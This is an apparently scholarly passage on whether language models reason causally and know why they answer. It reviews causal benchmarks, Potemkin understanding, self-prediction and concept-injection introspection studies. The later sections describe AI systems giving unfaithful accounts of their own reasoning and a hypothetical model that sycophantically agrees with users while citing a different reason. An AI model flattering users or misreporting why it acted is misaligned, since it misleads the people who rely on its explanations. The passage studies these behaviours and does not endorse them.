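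The experiments included 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", some with longer chains or shuffled statements. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and two other models answered 50% and 20%. GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, but an earlier version of the paper was online by then, so the questions may have been in its training data. GPT-3 also got a perfect score when the prompt included worked examples, though the researchers could not tell whether the examples had helped it understand the task or only given it something to copy. Perfect scores therefore didn't refute the conjecture, and poor scores gave it little support because a model can fail at causal questions for many reasons.

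### What the replies leave standing

One reply is that although training is passive, the data need not be observational. If a scientist pushes a barometer's needle down on a hundred randomly chosen days and reports storms on 50 of them, her report contains the result of an intervention, whoever reads it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that text contains many such reports, from scientific articles to accounts of people fixing faulty programs. People also write about what would have happened in particular cases, for example in inquests and match reports.

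This reply shows that the theorem does not apply to text in the simple way the argument needs. The theorem still limits what a model can learn about a matter if nobody has experimented on it and people have written down only what they observed. Reports of experiments also don't settle counterfactual questions that the experiments leave open. A model can learn from a coroner's report that the coroner thinks a patient would have survived without a treatment, but that opinion may rest on assumptions that no trial could check.

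Another reply is that learning causal facts from text does not rule out understanding them. Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning about altitude and temperature from measurements is what we mean by understanding, and that reading an article about them lacks this component. But most people who know that mountains are cold at the top, or that smoking causes cancer, have never measured either, and meteorologists learn much of their subject from books. If learning causes from other people's statements ruled out understanding, very few people would understand much beyond their own experience.

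The part of the argument that remains is that a system can repeat a cause without seeing what depends on it, like the boy who was told about the faulty wiring. People also read about causes after years of pushing, dropping and breaking things, and this experience may help them interpret what they read. A model trained only on text lacks it. Repeating a true causal statement is therefore not enough for understanding, though a system that learned the statement from text may still understand it.

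Lampinen and colleagues also challenge the conclusion that models can only repeat causal facts they have encountered. They trained a network to imitate an expert in small artificial worlds, each with five variables, A to E, and causal links that varied between worlds. The expert set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. During training, the network learned only from the expert's actions and their results. In every training world, changing D had no effect on E.

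The researchers then let the network act in new worlds where D had the strongest influence on E. It carried out the experiments, discovered the link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. No such link existed in its training worlds, so the network could not have remembered it and had instead learned a method for finding links.

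A further experiment tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, objects differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features mattered in each round, and the player had to experiment to find out which. The prompt contained four example rounds, and the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then play rounds in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

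Explanations can also resolve ambiguities in the data. The team trained networks on scenes where the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the scenes didn't show which feature mattered. Some networks also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later separated the three features, these networks tended to choose the object with the unique shape. The explanations supplied information that the scenes lacked, much as a meteorologist's causal graph does for a weather log.

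Lampinen and colleagues studied small worlds with few possible actions, and their networks learned from expert demonstrations. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. The networks needed to experiment during the test, so a chatbot that must answer without experimenting can use what it knows about experiments only if someone gives it the results. Still, the work refutes the general claim that a passive learner can only recite.

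It does not show that any particular chatbot does more than recite. The conjecture could still hold in a weaker form if "fact" included general rules, such as the rule that forcing an effect doesn't change its cause. But a model that had read this rule and applied it correctly to a new case would be doing what a good student does, and "parrot" would be a poor name for it. Testing whether a chatbot does more than recite requires asking it about cases that nobody has written about.

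### Tests with invented problems

Zhijing Jin and colleagues designed CLadder in 2023 for this purpose. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and computes the correct answer. Some stories are realistic, some make odd claims, such as that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs, and some use nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet". Each question is observational, interventional or counterfactual.

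Jin and colleagues also created Corr2Cause, a test in which a model is given correlations between abstract variables and must judge whether a causal claim follows from them. In 2023 they found that 17 language models did little better than chance on it. Models fine-tuned on such problems did well until the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. These results are now out of date. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, a 2025 study, used Corr2Cause to test DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It tries to explain why they do better than conventional models.

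CLadder scores have risen too. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2025) ran two open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions in the published set and compared their scores with the one Jin and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

| Model | All questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 70.40% | 62.05% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version (2025) | 78.03% | 67.94% |
| Qwen3, 32-billion-parameter version (2025) | 84.16% | 71.53% |

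When the two newer models could criticise each other's answers and revise their own, both reached nearly 90% overall and about 80% on counterfactual questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that current reasoning models regularly scored above 90% on newly generated CLadder questions.

They doubt that this shows causal reasoning. A model can answer many of the questions about whether an intervention would raise the chance of an outcome by comparing the first two probabilities in the story and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In the barometer example, this shortcut would give the wrong answer that forcing the needle to low makes a storm more likely. The shortcut works on CLadder because its questions seldom include cases like this.

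The team trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87%. Four open language models began with scores between 52% and 64%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 questions with answers, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000, above 94%. Small models improved about as fast as large ones, which suggests that the models were learning features of the question generator. The generator and its sample questions have been public since 2023, so commercial models may have learned the same features, although nobody outside the companies can check.

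Clarke and colleagues also removed information that a causal reasoner should need. Deleting the background story and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the correct answer could not be calculated, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some of this may be sensible guessing, since a reader who knows that smoking is harmful can fill in what a realistic story leaves out, but that would still be recall rather than the calculation the test is meant to measure.

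The models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but when the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong almost every time. On a second question, which differed from the first almost only in its variable names, it was right in only 8% of attempts. Someone who knew how to solve one of these problems could solve the other.

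Several leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, where guessing gives 50%. These scores may understate what the models can do, because the paper's appendix indicates that the prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have kept the models from working through the problem. The random forest scored 79.1% on the same questions, so CounterBench has usable patterns of its own. Clarke and colleagues infer that the language models were not using the same patterns as the random forest, which leaves it unclear what, if anything, the language models had learned from CLadder.

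So a high CLadder score is poor evidence that a model reasons about causes, and the CounterBench scores are poor evidence that it can't. The paper's suggestions for better tests include keeping the question generator secret and always reporting how well a simple method does on the same questions.

Computer programs allow a cleaner comparison of interventional and counterfactual questions, because running the program gives the correct answer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after an intervention, but answered fewer than half of the counterfactual questions correctly. The counterfactual questions also require inferring hidden values from what the program actually did, as with the chance factors behind Tuesday's storm. The paper argues that earlier tests often left this step out,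 so their supposedly counterfactual questions were really interventional.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested newer models on 220 open questions with no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Half of the score depended on whether the answer clearly stated each causal link it relied on, and half on criteria written for each question, such as keeping to the changed premise. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 59.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 56.3, and three other models between 52 and 55.1. All six stated their causal links less clearly on historical and social questions than on scientific ones.

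These scores are hard to interpret. All the grading was done by another model, GPT-5.4, which may favour answers like its own. The causal-link part of the score measures whether an answer expresses the links clearly, not whether they are true, so a well-written answer based on bad history could do well on it. The results still suggest that the models tested, which were recent when the paper appeared in August 2026, often skip steps or drift back to describing the actual world when they describe an imagined one.

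*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies a limit of tests like CLadder that better questions of the same kind wouldn't remove. These tests give the model the causal graph and the numbers, so it only has to calculate. Outside such tests, people usually have to judge first whether their evidence supports a causal claim. The weather station's keeper has to make this judgment about his log, because the log doesn't show which variables it leaves out.

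### Stating an idea and using it

A system's answers about its own output are another kind of evidence. People usually find it easier to judge something than to make it. Many more people can follow a novel than write one, and anyone who can write a good summary of a story can normally answer questions about that summary.

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues tested whether AI models understand what they can generate. For language, they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people in two ways. In the first, models and people produced answers to a task and also chose the best answer from a list. On 10 of 13 sets of tasks, at least one of the two models did better than people at producing answers and worse at choosing them, and on seven sets this was true of both. In the second, the models answered questions about text they had generated, and made mistakes that people reading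 the same text would seldom make. The researchers proposed that models, unlike people, can become good at generating something without first understanding it.

The comparison depends on how tempting the wrong options in the lists are. Very tempting options make choosing an answer harder than producing one, and this may affect models and people differently. A model that writes a good summary and then answers a question about it incorrectly may also have misread the question rather than misunderstood the material. The result still shows that one can't infer from a good explanation that its source could recognise a bad one.

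In 2025 Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a related gap, which they called Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They argued that an exam can test people's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. If a model can misunderstand in ways that people don't, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands.

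The team tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to classify examples, produce an example, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They reported failure rates of 55% for classifying and 40% for each of the other two tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

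The researchers also had models produce examples of a concept and later asked the same models whether the examples fit the concept. Some models often rejected their own examples, but the rates varied widely, and DeepSeek-R1 was among the most consistent.

The 55% rate means that about 27% of the answers were wrong, because classifying is a yes-or-no task and the team scaled the rate so that random guessing would score 100%. Some of these errors may have had little to do with the concept. Language models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter or a syllable, which makes rhyme and metre harder for them than for a reader who can hear the words.

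Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. People who know the grammar of their language still make slips when they are tired. Sceptics often say that a language model's good performance may not reflect competence. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) add that some of its bad performance may not reflect a lack of competence either. But they warn against dismissing failures as slips without independent evidence of what caused them. To show that a failure to rhyme is only a slip, for example, one could check whether it disappears when the prompt spells out how the words sound.

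A test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people arrive at their answers. GPT-3 matched nine-year-old children on classic false-belief stories, in which a character thinks an object is still where she left it. But language models did much worse after small changes to the stories that kept the point intact. Children who pass the standard version are probably reasoning about what the character believes, but the same score doesn't support that conclusion about a model.

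Both studies used older models, so their rates are weak evidence of how often current models contradict themselves. The gap they describe may not have closed, though, because GPT-5.2 seems to show a similar one in its treatment of two nearly identical causal questions. If understanding requires the abilities on Hills's list, a model that defines a concept but can't apply it has partial understanding at best, because it can explain but can't draw conclusions in similar cases. That combination would be very strange in a person.

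### The altered barometer

The barometer is a standard example of a correlation without direct causation, so its lesson appears in many texts. A language model that outputs "forcing the needle down won't bring a storm" may have inferred this or may be repeating the lesson. Changing the example can help distinguish these possibilities.

Suppose a town has wired its barometer to a machine that seeds clouds. Whenever the needle reads low, the machine runs and brings a storm on half of the days that would otherwise have stayed calm. Everything else works as before. Now suppose someone forces the needle to low. A storm would have come anyway with probability 0.5, and the machine brings one on half of the remaining days, so P(S=1 | do(N=1)) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Forcing the needle to high leaves the probability of a storm at 0.5.

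A system that uses the stated dependencies will now say that forcing the needle to low makes a storm more likely. One that repeats the usual lesson will say that it makes no difference. A third kind of system might have learned that when a familiar puzzle has an odd addition, the usual answer is wrong. It would get the wired town right for a bad reason. Asking about several towns exposes it:

| Town | Storm if the needle is seen at low | Storm if someone forces it to low | Storm if someone forces it to high |
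|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A low needle starts the machine | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Same wiring, but the machine has no power | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A separate, faultless pressure sensor starts the machine | 0.865 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| A low needle starts a machine that prevents half of all storms | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The usual lesson gives the wrong answer in the second and last towns. The rule that an odd addition reverses the lesson gives the wrong answer in the two towns where the machine has no power or takes its signal from the separate sensor, because the needle still doesn't affect the weather there.

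One can also ask whether a particular storm that came on a low-reading day would still have come if someone had held the needle at high. In the ordinary town, it certainly would have. In the town where a low needle starts the seeding machine, the machine might have caused the storm. There, 91% of low-reading days have a storm and 82% would have had one anyway, so the probability is 0.82 / 0.91, or about 90%. The results with computer programs suggest that a system that had learned only how to handle interventions would probably miss this.

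A system that passes on many such towns has combined the dependencies in the description and worked out their consequences. Repeating the lesson or simply reversing it wouldn't produce that pattern of answers. But the description supplied the dependencies, so passing doesn't show that the system knows anything about real weather. A bright child who had never heard of air pressure could pass, and so could the man in Searle's room if his rule book covered such cases. The test measures whether a system can use a causal model that somebody has described, which is one part of understanding a domain.

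The result would also lose its value if the towns became familiar, because a model can train on public examples. Experience with CLadder suggests that it might learn the habits of whoever writes the questions. Testers could keep changing the machine, the wiring and the wording, and replace the weather with nonsense words. They could also leave out whether the machine has power. A careful reasoner would then point out that the answer depends on the power. A system that confidently answers "0.75" is relying on what such questions usually include.

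Wrong answers need interpreting too. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides answering a counterfactual question into two steps: recognizing that the premise has changed and working out what follows. A system might miss the wire because the story resembles so many others, or it might identify the wire but fail to trace its effects. Asking "What does the machine do when someone pushes the needle down?" can show which happened. If the system answers that the machine seeds the clouds but still says that the push can't bring a storm, it has stated a dependency without using it, the same pattern that the Potemkin study found with definitions. A single wrong answer to a request for one word would show much less.

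Correct answers to all these questions don't reveal how a system reached them. Budding describes an experiment in which researchers altered a language model's internal state so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then said that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate, an answer the researchers had not edited. One could test the barometer answers the same way, by changing whatever internal state represents the wire and checking whether the answers about pushing the needle, Tuesday's storm and the machine all change. If only one changed, the others would not depend on a shared representation of the wire.

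A harder version of the test leaves out the machine and gives the system only the results of an experiment. The townspeople forced the needle to low on a hundred randomly chosen days and to high on a hundred others. Storms came on 75 of the low days and 50 of the high days. If forcing the needle down had no effect and the chance of a storm were 0.5, 75 or more storms would occur less than once in a million such trials. The usual lesson, that moving the needle doesn't affect the weather, is therefore almost certainly false in this town. A system that still holds to it is treating its training text as stronger evidence than the experiment. If the system instead rejects the lesson and looks for what could connect the needle to the storms, it has learned of a cause that nobody described to it.

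## Whether a system knows why it gave its answer

When someone asks a chatbot why it forecast a storm, they are asking about the chatbot, not the weather. Woodward's "what if things had been different" questions apply here too. A system that knows why it gave an answer must at least be right about what it would have answered given a different input.

A system can understand the weather without knowing why it gave a particular forecast. Suppose a system has all three barometer equations but also tends to agree with its users. A user writes that she is sure a storm is coming and asks for a forecast. The system forecasts a storm and, when she asks why, says that the pressure is low. Low pressure does bring storms, but the system would have forecast a calm day if she had written that she expected one, so its explanation doesn't give the real reason for its forecast.

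A system can also pass the test without understanding the weather. One that has learned the needle model gives a storm an 82% chance and explains that it did so because the needle reads low. It adds that it would have given 18% for a high reading, even if someone had just pushed the needle there. This accurately describes how the system answers, but the system is wrong about the weather, because pushing the needle doesn't change the chance of a storm.

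### Asking for a change that flips the answer

One test is to have a model alter an input so that its own answer would change, and then check whether the answer does change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on seven language models with three tasks:

- Income: whether a US resident of a given age and level of education earns more than $50,000 a year (1,920 cases).
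- House prices: whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 cases).
- Heart disease: whether a patient has it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 cases).

The cases covered every combination of the allowed values. The researchers collected each model's answer to every case separately, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. After each answer, they asked the model to revise the case so that it would have given the opposite answer. They then looked up the answer the model had given to the revised case in a fresh conversation. The test didn't depend on whether the answers were right about real houses or patients.

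The model could make any change in one version of the test, but had to make the smallest change that would work in the other. The prompt defined the size of a change as the change in each feature divided by that feature's full range, averaged over all the features. Adding a bedroom to a house counts as 0.0625, because it is a quarter of the range from one to five bedrooms and bedrooms are one of four features. The overshoot in the table is how much larger a successful change was than the smallest one that would have worked. The figures are for income, house prices and heart disease, in that order.

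| Model | Answer flipped, any change | Average overshoot, any change | Answer flipped, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 100%, 100% | 0.15, 0.32, 0.19 | 50%, 15%, 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.14, 0.41, 0.30 | 15%, 10%, 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89%, 92%, 94% | 0.11, 0.35, 0.41 | 11%, 13%, 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 78%, 91% | 0.06, 0.30, 0.30 | 10%, 21%, 25% |
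| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.11, 0.37, 0.47 | 67%, 18%, 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 100%, 100% | 0.15, 0.38, 0.34 | 52%, 19%, 19% |
| o3 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 50%, 40%, 32% |

When the models were free to choose any changes, they nearly always flipped their answers, but they changed far more than they needed to. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one it would price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost anyone could predict that a model would call this house expensive. The high success rates are therefore evidence of some knowledge about houses but hardly any evidence of self-knowledge.

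When the models had to make the smallest change, they usually changed too little. The revisions that worked were close to the smallest possible, overshooting by an average of about 0.07 or less for every model on every task. But on average the models found the exact smallest change in only 14.9% of cases.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable answers were not the main problem, since 91.4% of Llama's failed revisions on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Measuring distance was not the main problem for the three reasoning models either, since they picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other system would judge the revised house. When they told it to imagine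 seeing the revised house for the first time and to try at least five candidates, its success rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would output in a separate conversation.

The test is demanding, because an estate agent may know that floor area mattered most to her valuation without knowing the exact floor area at which she would change it. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a patient or a loan applicant is likely to ask which small change would have altered the decision, and on this evidence a model's answer is unreliable.

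### Reasons that sound right

Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with separate mechanisms for the final digits. When Anthropic's researchers asked it in 2025 how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists failures to describe such calculations among the ways models' reports about themselves can be inaccurate.

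Claude's description is correct as arithmetic, and it predicts what Claude would answer to other sums as long as both methods give the right total. But it is wrong about how Claude reached the total. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but none of the mechanisms the researchers found carries a 1, so Claude could not get 85 that way. Knowing why one gave an answer therefore requires being right about what one would have answered to other inputs, but that isn't enough if "why" refers to the method. Claude probably learned the description from texts that explain addition and the mechanisms from having to predict correct sums, and nothing in training required a connection between the two.

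People also misreport their reasons. In one study described in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the position, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about what would make someone choose as they did, rather than observing them, and that an observer with the same ideas would give the same reasons.

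The shoppers were wrong about what they would have chosen if the stockings had been in another order, whereas Claude was wrong only about its method. But Nisbett and Wilson's account of where such explanations come from fits both cases, and it suggests a test. If a model's explanations contain only what an observer could have guessed, they should be no more useful than an observer's.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. A second model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The measure was the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removed:

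(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

Raising accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 30%, because it gains 0.06 of a possible 0.20. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%.

The team then replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 models, for instance, scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Across the five families, another family's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the case that another capable model could also provide, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. The rest is evidence of some self-knowledge. In reasoning models, it might come from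 the reasoning they had already written out, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also had a small advantage.

About 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

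### Predicting one's own answers

A model might know things about itself that it leaves out of its explanations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this by comparing how well two models predicted Llama 3.1 70B's responses to new kinds of prompt. One was Llama itself, fine-tuned on examples of its own behaviour. The other was GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour.

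The questions were about some property of the output, such as its second letter, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured the more profitable option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Llama was right about itself 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Each model was more accurate about itself than the other model was, so the difference can't simply be that one model was more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

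The team also took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change that behaviour. None of these examples asked it to predict itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to comparisons of this kind. Two models may differ in training data or inductive biases, so each may learn its own patterns more easily without any introspection. The result with changed behaviour is harder to explain this way, because no example stated what GPT-4o's new answers would be.

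Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict itself by simulation. To predict the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally produce the word, perhaps "Fuji", and then read off the letter. This would explain why the models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. Like the farmer on her first day with the weather simulator, a model that simulates itself could predict its answer in a particular case, but it would have to try many altered cases and compare the results to learn which features of the input mattered.

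The advantage in self-prediction disappeared when models had to predict the effect of a change. Binder and colleagues had models predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of question to mistakes and oddities that models produce in ordinary use. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. It had apparently relied on what the names suggested rather than on the code.

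The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Training improved their predictions, even on kinds of prompt the models had not trained on. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both models are small, and the team notes that another 2026 study did find an advantage for self-prediction when researchers planted hints in the prompts.

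An outsider can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave in a set of evaluations. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the same records, the correlation was 0.28.

The best evidence that models have special access to themselves concerns short outputs that they could simulate in one step. To know why it gave an answer, a model must be right about how changing the input would affect that answer, and the evidence for special access is weaker and mixed in this case.

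### Concepts planted in a network

Other experiments test whether a model can directly report on its internal states. In work that Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey planted concepts in Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's internal activity when it was asked about dust, then subtracted its average activity for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected one.

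A trial counted as a success only if the model detected the injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition ruled out cases in which the model inferred the injection from its own writing about dust. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use reported one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

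Another of these experiments came closer to asking a model why it gave its answer. Lindsey made Opus 4.1 appear to have answered "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in its activity before the word appeared, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states, not only on whether the word made sense. Such a report can also be wrong, since Lindsey had chosen the word even when the model said it was intended.

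Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must affect the report without the model having to read its own output. And before making the report, the model must represent the state as its own. Lindsey says that he hasn't demonstrated the last condition directly, and that models still usually fail to introspect.

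Researchers have since reproduced the detection result in models whose internal states anyone can inspect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters raised the probability the model assigned to reporting it, although its answers usually denied the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a study in which Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injected concepts. These models detected up to 95.5% of injections and correctly named 71.2% of new concepts, without false alarms.

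Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting a planted concept shows that a model represents its internal states as such. In the original design, a planted concept was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the original result, often reported a planted concept in these trials too. The models still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when they could also answer that the prompt had manipulated them.

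This counts against the strongest interpretation of the 2025 results, but Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, and they conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient. A person can also notice a disturbance in their thinking without knowing what caused it. Passing the stricter test would show that a model can detect a planted concept, but not that it knows which parts of a question led to its answer.

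### When "what would it have said?" has no answer

All of these tests assume there is a fact about what a model would have answered. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so there may be no such fact. Suppose a model says yes to one input with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.5, and it said yes to the first. Whether it would have said yes to the second depends on what happens to the random draw.

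- One shared draw: the program draws a number u, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and outputs yes when u is below the probability. Since the model said yes, u was below 0.6. The answer to the second input would also have been yes if u was below 0.5, which has probability 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.
- A fresh draw: the program draws a new number for the second input, so the first answer is no guide and the probability is 0.5.
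- One shared draw, used in reverse: for the second input, the program outputs yes when u is above 0.5. Only values between 0.5 and 0.6 give yes both times, so the probability is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

The model's output probabilities are the same in all three cases, so we could not distinguish the cases however many times we ran it on each input, just as we cannot distinguish the two treatments with any trial.

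*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the question definite by fixing the random draw. The method scores each candidate word by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the word's probability. It then selects the word with the highest score, which ensures that each word is selected with the probability the model assigned it. To find out what the model would have written given a different input, the method keeps the random numbers, changes the input and recomputes the scores. A selected word stays selected unless another word has become more likely relative to it. With only two possible words, the method gives the same 0.83 as the shared u.

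*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) addresses the case where nobody recorded the random numbers used to generate a text. It infers random numbers that could have produced the text, then reuses them to generate a counterfactual version, just as one would infer the chance factors behind Tuesday's storm before asking how Tuesday could have gone differently.

With more than two words, keeping u fixed doesn't settle the answer, because it also depends on the order in which the program arranges them. Suppose the words A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after one input, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 after another. The program lays the words end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and selects the one that u falls on. If the order is A, B, C, then C covers 0.7 to 1 both times, so a model that wrote C after the first input would certainly have written it after the second.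 If the order is A, C, B, then C covers 0.4 to 0.7 the first time and 0.3 to 0.6 the second, so the probability that the model would have written C again is two thirds.

If the engineers know how their model selects words and have kept its random numbers, they can find out what it would have written with the same numbers. But they still have to decide to hold those numbers fixed, as we do when we judge that a bet on heads would have won. Without that decision, there is no single answer to what the model would have written, and "I would have said no" is too strong a claim about the second input. The model would only have been slightly less likely to say yes.

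Testers can avoid randomness by making the model always select its most likely word, as Mayne, Kearns and colleagues did in their main experiments for every model except o3. They can also ask how often the answer would change, as Karvonen and colleagues did by collecting 30 responses to each prompt. Randomness does not explain most of the failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues calculated that someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8% on their measure, but predictors who were given the model's explanations scored only 35.6%.

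### Checking an explanation

Suppose an evaluator asks a system why it forecast a storm, and it says the pressure was low. She can conclude that it knows something about storms, or at least about how people explain them. The explanation may also help her a little in predicting its other forecasts. But its plausibility is not evidence that the system based its forecast on the pressure, because the system that agrees with its users would give the same explanation. The Potemkin study found that a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Similarly, a model can give a good reason for its answer without having acted on that reason.

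Suppose the system predicts that it would have forecast a calm day if the pressure had been high, and rerunning it with high pressure confirms this. Anyone who knows that low pressure brings storms could have made that prediction. The evaluator learns more by asking what the system would have forecast if the user had expected a calm day. If the system correctly predicts that it would have agreed with the user, it has shown knowledge of its own behavior that it could not have inferred from meteorology.

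A correct prediction still doesn't show that the system used introspection. The evaluator should give an outsider the same information and see whether it predicts as well. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison using tests in which models learn from examples to report labels that researchers have computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well. For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the system used introspection. Someone who learns from a friend that she gets irritable when hungry is still right about herself.

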